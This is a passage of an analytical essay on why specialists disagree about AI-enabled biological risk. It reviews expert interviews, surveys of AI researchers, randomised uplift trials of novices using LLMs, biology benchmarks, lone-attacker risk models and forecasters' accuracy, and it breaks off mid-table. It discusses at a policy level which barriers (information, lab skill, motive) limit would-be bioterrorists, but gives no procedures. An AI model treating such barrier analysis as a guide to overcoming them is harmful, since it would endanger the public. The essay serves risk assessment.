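Nine of the 12 experts were worried about AI in some form, but only two of the nine clearly said that LLMs worried them. Three experts doubted that LLMs mattered much, including one of the two general doubters, who thought a model could provide nothing that a Google search wouldn't turn up.

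The experts disagreed sharply. One called the idea that language models widen access to dangerous biology "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", but took design tools seriously enough to want the US government to immediately fund better ways of screening DNA orders. Another was alarmed by what language models might explain to somebody who didn't know which questions to ask. A third, who had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist, found the discussion of AI "a little too alarmist" but accepted that some of the technology was potentially very powerful.

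80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, the interviewers' own summary, reports that the experts generally agreed that AI posed new risks but differed over how large and how immediate these were. This is fair, but it leaves out their disagreement over which kind of AI was dangerous, which seems at least as important. Experts who disagree about whether chatbots are dangerous can still agree that "AI poses new risks".

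The interviews took place about a year before publication, in roughly the second half of 2023, so the opinions are now around three years old. The comparison with a Google search was already doubtful by 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed most specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. The expert who was alarmed by LLMs said they might be "incredibly skilled" at creating bioweapons within a year, which did not happen in that time. Several of the 12 have probably changed their minds since then, but nobody knows in which direction.

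The interviewees also acknowledged how little anyone had studied the subject. One thought that very few people in the world had spent more than a few hundred hours on AI and biological risk, and another said that the field had no established experts yet. The interviewees' first opinions, whether sceptical or worried, therefore deserve less weight than their titles suggest.

### Whether AI researchers worry more

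The interviewee who had heard it all before also complained that technologists have long made the misuse of biology sound easier than it is. If they still do, AI researchers should be more worried about AI-enabled pandemics than biologists are. Several large surveys of AI researchers look as though they could help test this.

The most recent survey to touch on weapons is another Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. One of the 24 risks they considered was the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. It was the risk most often named among their top three concerns, although only 27% named it. Those who rated its severity gave it, on average, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried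 on as they were, and a 12% chance with practical and affordable precautions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of biology and biosecurity experts found a median forecast of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic, or about 1.5% over five years. This figure isn't comparable with the AI specialists' 21%, because the two groups were forecasting different things. The 14-fold ratio between the figures therefore doesn't show that AI specialists are 14 times as worried.

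Saeri and colleagues' category covers malicious software, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A panel member could have reached 21% by considering only hacking, so biological attacks might account for almost all of that figure or almost none of it.

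The panel members' comments suggest that many of them did have hackers in mind. Of the five comments that Saeri and colleagues printed as examples for this category, four are about cyberattacks and the fifth mentions biology only in passing. One panel member wrote that cyberattacks already do more damage each year than the threshold for a catastrophe, but gave that threshold as $20 billion when it was $100 billion.

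A few people like that can have a large effect, because the 21% is a mean and the 0.3% is a median. Of the 272 specialists, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Suppose that ten of the 84 had said a catastrophe was certain, because they thought cybercrime already qualified, and the other 74 had said 10%. The mean would be

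(10 × 100% + 74 × 10%) / 84 ≈ 21%,

while the median would be 10%. The real answers were surely messier than this, but the example shows how far a mean can move when a minority reads the question differently.

The panel also gave high probabilities to nearly every risk. It put at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on 18 of the 24 risks, and at least 5% on all of them even with precautions. It gave inaccurate information from chatbots a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, so its 21% for weapons doesn't show special alarm about them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their study is good evidence of which AI risks such specialists rank highest, but very poor evidence of how likely they think a pandemic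 is.

In an earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. One of the scenarios was dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. According to DailyAI, over 70% were significantly worried by a group of scenarios that included this one. A similar share of national security experts, 70%, told the Institute for Security and Technology that AI does or soon will meaningfully increase the risk of a bioweapon.

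The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the two professions agree. The AI researchers rated how much concern a scenario deserves, while the security experts judged whether a risk is increasing. "Powerful tools" is also a broad phrase, so a researcher worried about automated hacking could have agreed without considering the example.

The virus scenario didn't stand out either. In the abstract of the study's journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart mention misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, but leave engineered viruses among the "other scenarios". Some participants disliked the whole approach. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he regretted answering because the questions about extinction didn't say how it would happen. The same objection applies to the virus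 question, which doesn't specify what the AI can do or who is using it, so the 2,778 respondents had to make their own assumptions, which will have differed.

AI researchers say something quite different when they aren't prompted. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 of them, which they believe is the largest such survey so far. They suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats, much as Olvera argued about biosecurity. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted the worries that researchers described in their own words. Misinformation accounted for 8.8% and effects on jobs for 7.1%. Another category was misuse, such as a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could include a bioweapon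 or a fake video.

The figures of over 70% in 2023 and single digits in 2026 came from different question formats, so the contrast does not mean that AI researchers became less worried. Respondents can tick "substantial concern" beside every item on a list, but they usually write only one or two things in an empty box, so even a common worry gets a small share. A list probably exaggerates how much people think about engineered viruses, and an empty box understates how many would be worried if the subject came up. The list is the better way to find out whether AI researchers share the worry, and the empty box is the better way to find out whether it is on their minds.

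The comparison also depends on which AI researchers are asked. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. He asked how far they agreed, on a scale from one to five, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. AI-safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The gap between safety researchers and others in AI is so wide that "AI researchers" is hardly a useful category for this comparison. However, Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship he was on, and he didn't ask about biology.

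Field's survey also shows how the wording of a question can mislead. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have thought the risks were real and worth a professional's attention, but exaggerated in the newspapers. Asking about only one of the statements would have misrepresented their views, and the same could easily happen in a survey of virologists.

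AI-safety researchers probably worry more about AI-enabled pandemics than the average biologist does, because they have chosen a career built around severe risks and most biologists haven't. There is no good evidence that AI researchers in general worry more than biologists. Nobody seems to have asked random samples of both professions an identically worded question about the same event, with the same death toll and time limit. If such a survey found that AI researchers were more worried, the reason could be that they had noticed how fast the models were improving before biologists did, but it could equally be that they had no experience of laboratory work, where experiments can fail for months without explanation.

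## Why specialists disagree about information, laboratory skill and motive

Specialists can agree about what information an LLM can provide and still disagree about how much danger it adds. Some may think that attackers could always find the information and failed for other reasons. Specialists may also disagree about how much laboratory skill an AI system can teach, and about whether anybody able to start a pandemic would want to. An attacker would need information, skill and motive, so a specialist who thinks any one of these is very scarce will rate the risk as low.

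### Whether attackers lack information

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, studies why biological weapons programmes fail. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she argued that policymakers had wrongly assumed that access to materials and equipment is the main barrier to biological weapons, as it is to nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons require rare material and expensive, specialised technology, so governments try to control those. Biological materials and equipment have many peaceful uses and are widely sold, so people inferred that biological weapons must be easy to make. She thinks the real obstacle is knowledge, mostly experience that scientists can't get from books.

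She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The Soviet Union opened one large facility in the 1970s and staffed it with leading virologists from a nearby university. The virologists still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with veterans from another facility teaching them. The American programme started without veterans, and its scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. Experience with one agent helped little with the next, so a group that switched agents had to start again. By her account, only these two countries succeeded, and their success was limited.

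This is good evidence that expertise in civilian biology isn't enough to build an arsenal. It is weaker evidence about a pandemic started by a few people, because armies wanted weapons they could store and rely on, and someone who wanted only to cause an outbreak might settle for less. Richard Moulange, the policy manager who called for deep concern about AI and biology, reads the Soviet record differently. He told 80,000 Hours that the programme very likely produced usable weapons in large quantities, including transmissible viruses, and that biological weapons were therefore viable long before AI. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a superpower can succeed at something a cult can't do.

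When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, their first reaction was that of course terrorists could. She then asked them to talk through the work from beginning to end. At each stage they thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and one Russian scientist eventually conceded that it wasn't so simple. A two-minute poll might therefore record more confidence in terrorists' abilities than a long survey would.

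Olvera makes a related argument from her interviews with laboratory veterans. Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, and LLMs have made them easier to find. If attackers failed when the instructions were already in libraries, finding them faster shouldn't help much.

But besides finding documents, an LLM can answer follow-up questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, which is closer to a supervisor's role than a library's. How much this matters depends on how much of a supervisor's help can be put into words.

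### How much skill a chatbot can teach

Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Experienced researchers develop a feel for their materials and equipment, and notice when something looks wrong. A beginner working alone may not notice the problem for weeks, and may never learn what caused it.

A reader who had worked with DNA commented under Olvera's essay that this was "a slight exaggeration", and thought ordinary hand-eye coordination and a first-year college education would be enough for most of the work. The reader didn't expect biological weapons to become a huge problem very soon, but objected mainly to tacit knowledge as the explanation. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but some scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, have since made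 the argument in more detail. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimated how long a beginner needs to acquire different skills.

| Skill | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
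| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue in the essay that calling all of this "tacit knowledge" treats several barriers as one and makes that barrier look higher than it is. They accept that expert judgement takes years to develop, but think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. They have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, so both sides of this dispute include people who have worked at the bench.

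Specialists disagree about how often someone following known instructions would run into a problem whose solution isn't written down. Olvera's interviewees describe months of failed attempts as normal. Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, take part in a yearly competition to engineer biological systems. Those figures show that many people can learn the basics, but nearly all of them had a teacher nearby.

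Moulange accepts that chatbots can't do physical laboratory work, but argues that much of what specialists called tacit knowledge turned out to be diagnosis, and that models do this better than experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. He complains, fairly, that sceptics at conferences often haven't heard of the test. Olvera knows the test, but considers it an open question whether such tests capture enough practical skill to predict what happens in a laboratory. Turner has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is similarly concerned with the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

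Both sides of the argument cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors and microbiologists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in the 1990s harmed nobody. Olvera thinks the cult's mistakes at several stages show what happens when people have instructions but no relevant experience. Moulange says an AI system could definitely help with some of those mistakes today. That assumes the cult would have noticed them and asked for help. The reader who replied to Olvera thought the cult was so freakishly incompetent that its failure might not be repeated.

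### Novices at the bench and at the keyboard

In early experiments on uplift, participants wrote plans. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, the attack plans of teams with an LLM and the internet did not score significantly better than those of teams with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues relied partly on that result in their reassuring review later that year.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. One group had internet access, and the other also had the best LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions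 over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions on how to do the work.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Sceptics can reasonably cite this as the most realistic public test so far, and say that access to an expert-level adviser did not visibly increase the number of people who finished.

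However, so few people finished that the trial would more likely than not have missed a true doubling. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at smaller steps. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks. In one of these, keeping cells alive, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62. They built this model after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that the LLMs helped a little.

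Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks went by, those with LLMs considered the models less helpful, while those without them increasingly believed that LLMs would have helped.

The trial also tests the argument about tacit knowledge, apart from the question of AI. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues' claim that people can pick up basic skills in weeks. But only one in 15 completed the whole core sequence, which is closer to what Olvera's interviewees would expect.

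Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested work done entirely on computers and got a very different result. They gave novices eight sets of biology questions and planning problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs also beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no LLM.

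The study had 57 participants, but only ten, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. A ratio also doesn't show the starting level, since a rise from 2% to 8% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold improvements. Even so, an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it supports Moulange's view that LLMs can give beginners knowledge that used to require training.

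Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better AI can't explain the difference between their results. The time available probably explains part of it. Someone with an afternoon to answer a hard virology question may never find the answer on the internet, but someone with eight weeks can watch videos, try something, fail and search again. Suppose 80% of internet users and 90% of LLM users eventually find a workable method, and 8% of those in either group can then carry it out. The success rates would be 6.4% and 7.2%, which are too close for a trial with 153 people to distinguish. These figures are invented and rest on Olvera's view that physical skill is the bottleneck.

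The models' advice may also have been poor. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on a step that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing materials and a method for one of the core tasks. Only 29 people in the LLM group used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. This put the success rate at 21%, which made poor laboratory skill look like the main problem, but many of the 56 had also requested the wrong materials and then used those.

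So the hands-on part of this task was perhaps half as hard as it had seemed, and bad advice accounted for more of the failures. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable overall. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

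This reanalysis is awkward for the sceptics in one respect, because AI companies can fix bad advice much more easily than they can make up for poor laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio's staff are not neutral on this subject, but their recount relies on notebook records, and someone else could easily check it.

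### Newer models and trained scientists

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with late-2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence is about systems that are now well out of date. The newer results are smaller or less direct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes a test in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. Nine of the ten people who used the new model, Beam, scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used an existing model, Kimi K3. The test compared two AI models with each other, so it didn't measure uplift over the internet, but it does show that most novices with a 2026 model still scored zero on a demanding planning task.

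Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested whether AI systems could decide which experiment to run next, using 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. Choosing the next experiment looks like the expert judgement at the bottom of Jia and colleagues' table, and the results suggest that AI still has trouble with it. However, the criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory did, so a sensible alternative would lose marks. Someone copying known work would also face fewer such decisions than a researcher looking for a new drug.

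Trained scientists may benefit more from AI than beginners, because they ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, significantly higher than the 0.37 for those with only the internet. The judges still considered none of the plans fully workable.

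That trial also took place on paper. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of uplift for trained scientists, which is a serious gap if they are the people most able to do harm. The evidence of what such a trial would find is indirect. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Moulange has heard from doctoral students who find AI transformational as an endlessly patient adviser, though he acknowledges this is anecdotal.

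### Whether anyone capable would want one

Even an AI that coached laboratory work perfectly would be harmless if nobody wanted to misuse it. Olvera argues that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons, since an attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads and would struggle to protect their own side without revealing the plan. For almost any real goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. She adds that AI also makes those alternatives easier, so it may not change which method an attacker prefers.

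By her count, the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to kill anyone. This record supports her view that few people try, but it can't rule out a risk as high as the worried specialists suggest. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic had been 1% a year, the probability of going 45 years without one would be 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%. At 6% a year, it would still be about 6%.

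The record also can't show whether people lack the motive or the ability. People may not try because they don't expect to succeed, in which case better AI could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Olvera allows for something like this, and mentions that economic upheaval could produce more people with a grievance.

Moulange replies that intent may be low but isn't zero. He points out that Soviet leaders intended to use their biological weapons in a large war with the United States. He also cites public testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, who told a Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Moulange takes this as evidence against the argument that nobody would use a weapon that might infect their own side. People without a security clearance can't check the records, and "strategically"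 sounds more like a government or an organised group than a lone attacker. The testimony therefore supports concern about AI helping states more than concern about AI helping amateurs.

Some of the disagreement about motive comes from imagining different attackers. Olvera is convincing about people with political aims, who need to be able to stop an attack once they've won. Her cost-benefit argument is much weaker for someone who wants as many deaths as possible, the kind of attacker SecureBio's researchers worry about. Such people are clearly rare, but nobody knows whether there are ten of them in the world or 10,000, and laboratory trials can't measure this.

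### How modest disagreements multiply

Specialists who estimate the risk usually multiply several uncertain quantities, so fairly small disagreements about each can produce a very large one about the total. In this invented example, two specialists differ by a factor of three on each of four quantities.

| Quantity | Specialist A | Specialist B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary skill | 10,000 | 30,000 |
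| Chance that each of them tries in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
| Chance that nobody stops the attempt | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that it then starts an epidemic | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of an epidemic in a given year | 0.002% | 0.16% |

Specialist A expects one such epidemic in 50,000 years and Specialist B one in about 600. Their totals differ by a factor of 81 because they differ threefold on each of four quantities, although neither would find any one of the other's answers outrageous. When Parry and colleagues asked about human-caused outbreaks, answers in the top quarter were at least 200 times as high as those in the bottom quarter. A difference of slightly under fourfold on each of four quantities would be enough to produce that gap.

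The effect is this strong only because Specialist B gives the higher figure for all four quantities. If each specialist were higher on two, the differences would cancel out. Very large gaps therefore suggest that some specialists consistently give more worrying estimates and others more reassuring ones, perhaps because a general attitude affects all their answers.

Olvera's two experts gave very different estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Michael Montague began with 400,000 to 700,000 people, at least four times as many as Matt Sharkey. He then assumed that 10% had the specialised knowledge, that 10% of laboratories had the right equipment and that 1% of people could work unsupervised for long enough. Multiplying these leaves one person in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people. Sharkey's assumptions ruled out a much smaller share of people. According to Olvera, they disagreed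 mainly about how hard one step is and whether colleagues would notice. Montague's method also treats his three conditions as unrelated, but people with the specialised knowledge probably tend to work in laboratories with the right equipment, which would make the true number higher than his.

Righetti's model of lone attackers makes these judgements explicit. It has six inputs: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would start a sustained outbreak, and how many people that outbreak would kill. He estimates the first four separately for three types of people. The table compares today with his scenario of AI coaching.

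| Type of person | Number | Could make a virus, now → with AI | Would try each year, per million, now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or maths | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Other | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For the biology PhDs, the present figures give 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 1,000,000 = 0.009 capable attempts a year. Adding the other two groups raises this to 0.017, or about one every 60 years. Righetti expects roughly half of these attackers to be caught or stopped and a fifth of the remaining attacks to take off. That gives a chance of about 0.17% a year, close to the 0.15% he published from simulations with varying inputs.

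Righetti's figure of about 1% a year with AI implies 14,000 expected deaths, up from 2,000. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, with medians of 0.6% and 8,000 deaths. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, so he thinks it is just about possible that the risk would be no higher than today's central estimate.

In the table, AI doubles the number of capable biology PhDs but does not change their motives. Among other science graduates, it makes 11 times as many people capable and doubles the share who would try, so 22 times as many capable people would try. At least nine-tenths of the added risk therefore comes from people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. A sceptic who accepted every other number in the model but thought chatbots can't teach laboratory skill to outsiders could conclude that AI would only double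 the risk, rather than multiply it by about seven. Someone who accepted everything Righetti says about AI, but shared Olvera's doubts about motive and thought a tenth as many people would try, would get a tenth of his total.

Righetti, who is also an author of the Active Site trial, would consider the laboratory threshold crossed if a randomised trial showed AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. In the Active Site trial, the group with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse than the group without it, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. On that evidence the models of mid-2025 fell short of the threshold, though most of the participants were undergraduates and the virus was a harmless substitute. Even if a new trial crossed the threshold, the question of motive would remain. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would associate even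 a fivefold uplift in such a trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

The results from the trial's internet group are less reassuring. Righetti assumed that 1% of science graduates could make a virus without AI, but 6.6% of these near-beginners finished the core tasks using only a web browser. They worked with an easier virus, and someone else had paid for and stocked their laboratory, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if his 1% is too low, the risk without AI is already higher than he thought.

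## How well specialists forecast AI progress and laboratory results

Estimates of the danger in 2028 depend on how good AI will be by then, and most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey underestimated its progress. Most of the experts predicted that LLMs would probably reach the abilities in the survey's questions between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 reached one of them, matching the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. LLMs had probably also reached a second, giving strong long-form answers to questions about creating biological threats.

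The participants were wrong about a system that already existed in an early version. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, the month the survey began, although the public couldn't use it yet.

Someone who understands viruses perfectly can still underrate the risk by underrating AI. Suppose a specialist puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI can match the top virologists and 0.2% if it can't. If she gives AI a 10% chance of managing this by 2028, her overall forecast is

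0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.33%.

If she gave it a 90% chance, her forecast would be 1.37%, about four times as high, with no change in her views on biology.

The survey's conditional forecasts avoid this problem, but they depend on another guess, about how much an AI that does well in an exam would help someone in a laboratory. A specialist who underestimates AI's exam results and overestimates its usefulness in the laboratory could make a reasonable overall forecast by luck.

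Like biologists, other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* revisits its 2022 tournament on extinction and scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened on those four questions, and specialists in the field had given 24.6%. By contrast, both groups greatly overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

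More recent forecasts of AI have the same bias. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Their commercial interest in sounding optimistic is a good reason to be cautious about what they say, but their forecasts of the speed of AI progress were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records.

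### What virologists expected from beginners

The Active Site trial let specialists forecast something much closer to their own work. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of beginners would complete all three core laboratory tasks, with and without LLMs. Hong and colleagues report the assumptions that the trial's planners had made when deciding how many people to recruit.

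| Forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 participants (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest from the result. They imply that about 23 of the 76 people with only the internet would finish, and about 31 of the 77 with LLMs. In fact, five people with only the internet finished, and four with LLMs. The superforecasters' medians imply about six and 12, so they were nearly right about beginners without AI but overestimated how much AI would help. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

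Virologists also seem to have expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than superforecasters did, an increase of a third rather than a doubling. In percentage points, however, the gap between the virologists' medians is larger, at ten points compared with eight for the superforecasters.

The last column also divides one median by another, and the result can differ greatly from the gain a typical forecaster expected. For example, three virologists might forecast rises from 10% to 40%, from 30% to 90% and from 35% to 38%. The medians would be 30% and 40%, as in the table, so the ratio would be 1.3, even though two of the three expected AI to at least triple the success rate. Parry and colleagues would have to publish the median of the individual ratios to show whether virologists expected less from AI.

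None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for beginners with LLMs. If virologists didn't differ from the others, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. Parry and colleagues also resampled the real answers at random many times. Superforecasters came out lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in more than 75% of the resamples. They call this order robust, but that is too strong a word when the order may have changed in almost a quarter of the resamples.

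The list of the most accurate individuals is better evidence that virologists did poorly. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, we would expect about three virologists in the top 15, and the chance of finding none would be about 1.5%. However, the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary. All 12 questions also came from a single trial in which few people succeeded, which favored anyone inclined to give low numbers, and the virologists might have come first if beginners had done surprisingly well.

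Oddly, the people who know laboratory work best expected too much from beginners, even on individual tasks. A forecast that 30% will finish all three tasks implies that at least 30% will finish each one. In the internet group of Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 18% succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a virus. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how much they once had to learn, or perhaps they would have been less confident after talking through each step, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's weapons scientists were.

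Specialists can also misjudge which parts of the work are difficult. The trial's planners had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but they still expected nearly three times as many people in the internet group to finish as actually did. Yet beginners were much better than expected at keeping cells alive, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, while they struggled to assemble DNA from written instructions.

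These virologists' median forecast was that almost a third of beginners would finish using only the internet, given a stocked laboratory and eight weeks. That doesn't fit the sceptics' picture of laboratory scientists as people who think outsiders exaggerate what a beginner can do. If the forecast is right, AI would matter less, because many people could already do the work without it. A virologist with this view could worry more than most people about human-caused epidemics but be less concerned than most about what AI adds to them.

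### What the result did to their concern

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told participants the results and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 (40%) lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. This contradicts Parry and colleagues' summary that most forecasters revised their estimates slightly downwards.

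That change is small, given that the median forecast for beginners with LLMs had been about five times too high. Some participants may have thought that a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about 2028, while others may have worried mainly about trained scientists, states or laboratory accidents. Participants cut their forecasts of beginners' ability to make a virus considerably more than their forecasts of an outbreak, which suggests that many didn't see beginners as the main source of the danger.

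The trial may also have understated what AI can do. Luca Righetti, one of its authors, discusses this in an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. He notes that 40% of the participants with LLMs never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. People might also get better at using the models, or build tools around them, in the months after a release. Righetti doesn't know whether such trials understate or overstate AI's effect outside the laboratory, but he still thinks the result suggests that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from the exam scores.

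The range of opinion narrowed considerably in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus, and they may be right. But participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group. Agreement also doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. After seeing the results, half of the participants forecast that between 6% and 7.5% of beginners with LLMs would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. In a trial of the same size, one more success would raise the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone could easily put the result outside that range.

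Parry and colleagues also asked how participants' forecasts would change if a repeat in 2026 had a more alarming result. If 25% of beginners succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the beginners succeeded, it was 1.3%. The experts in the 2025 survey had given almost the same answer, 1.25%, if LLMs enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The tasks and the definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat, but the similarity suggests that the forecasts aren't just noise.

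These conditional forecasts help test the idea that specialists are relaxed only because they underrate AI. In a hypothetical comparison, one person expects AI to improve slowly and another expects it to improve fast, but both use the group's median forecasts for each result. The probabilities of the three results are invented.

| Share of beginners who succeed with LLMs | Outbreak risk if so | Probability, slow view | Probability, fast view |
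|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 15% | 40% |
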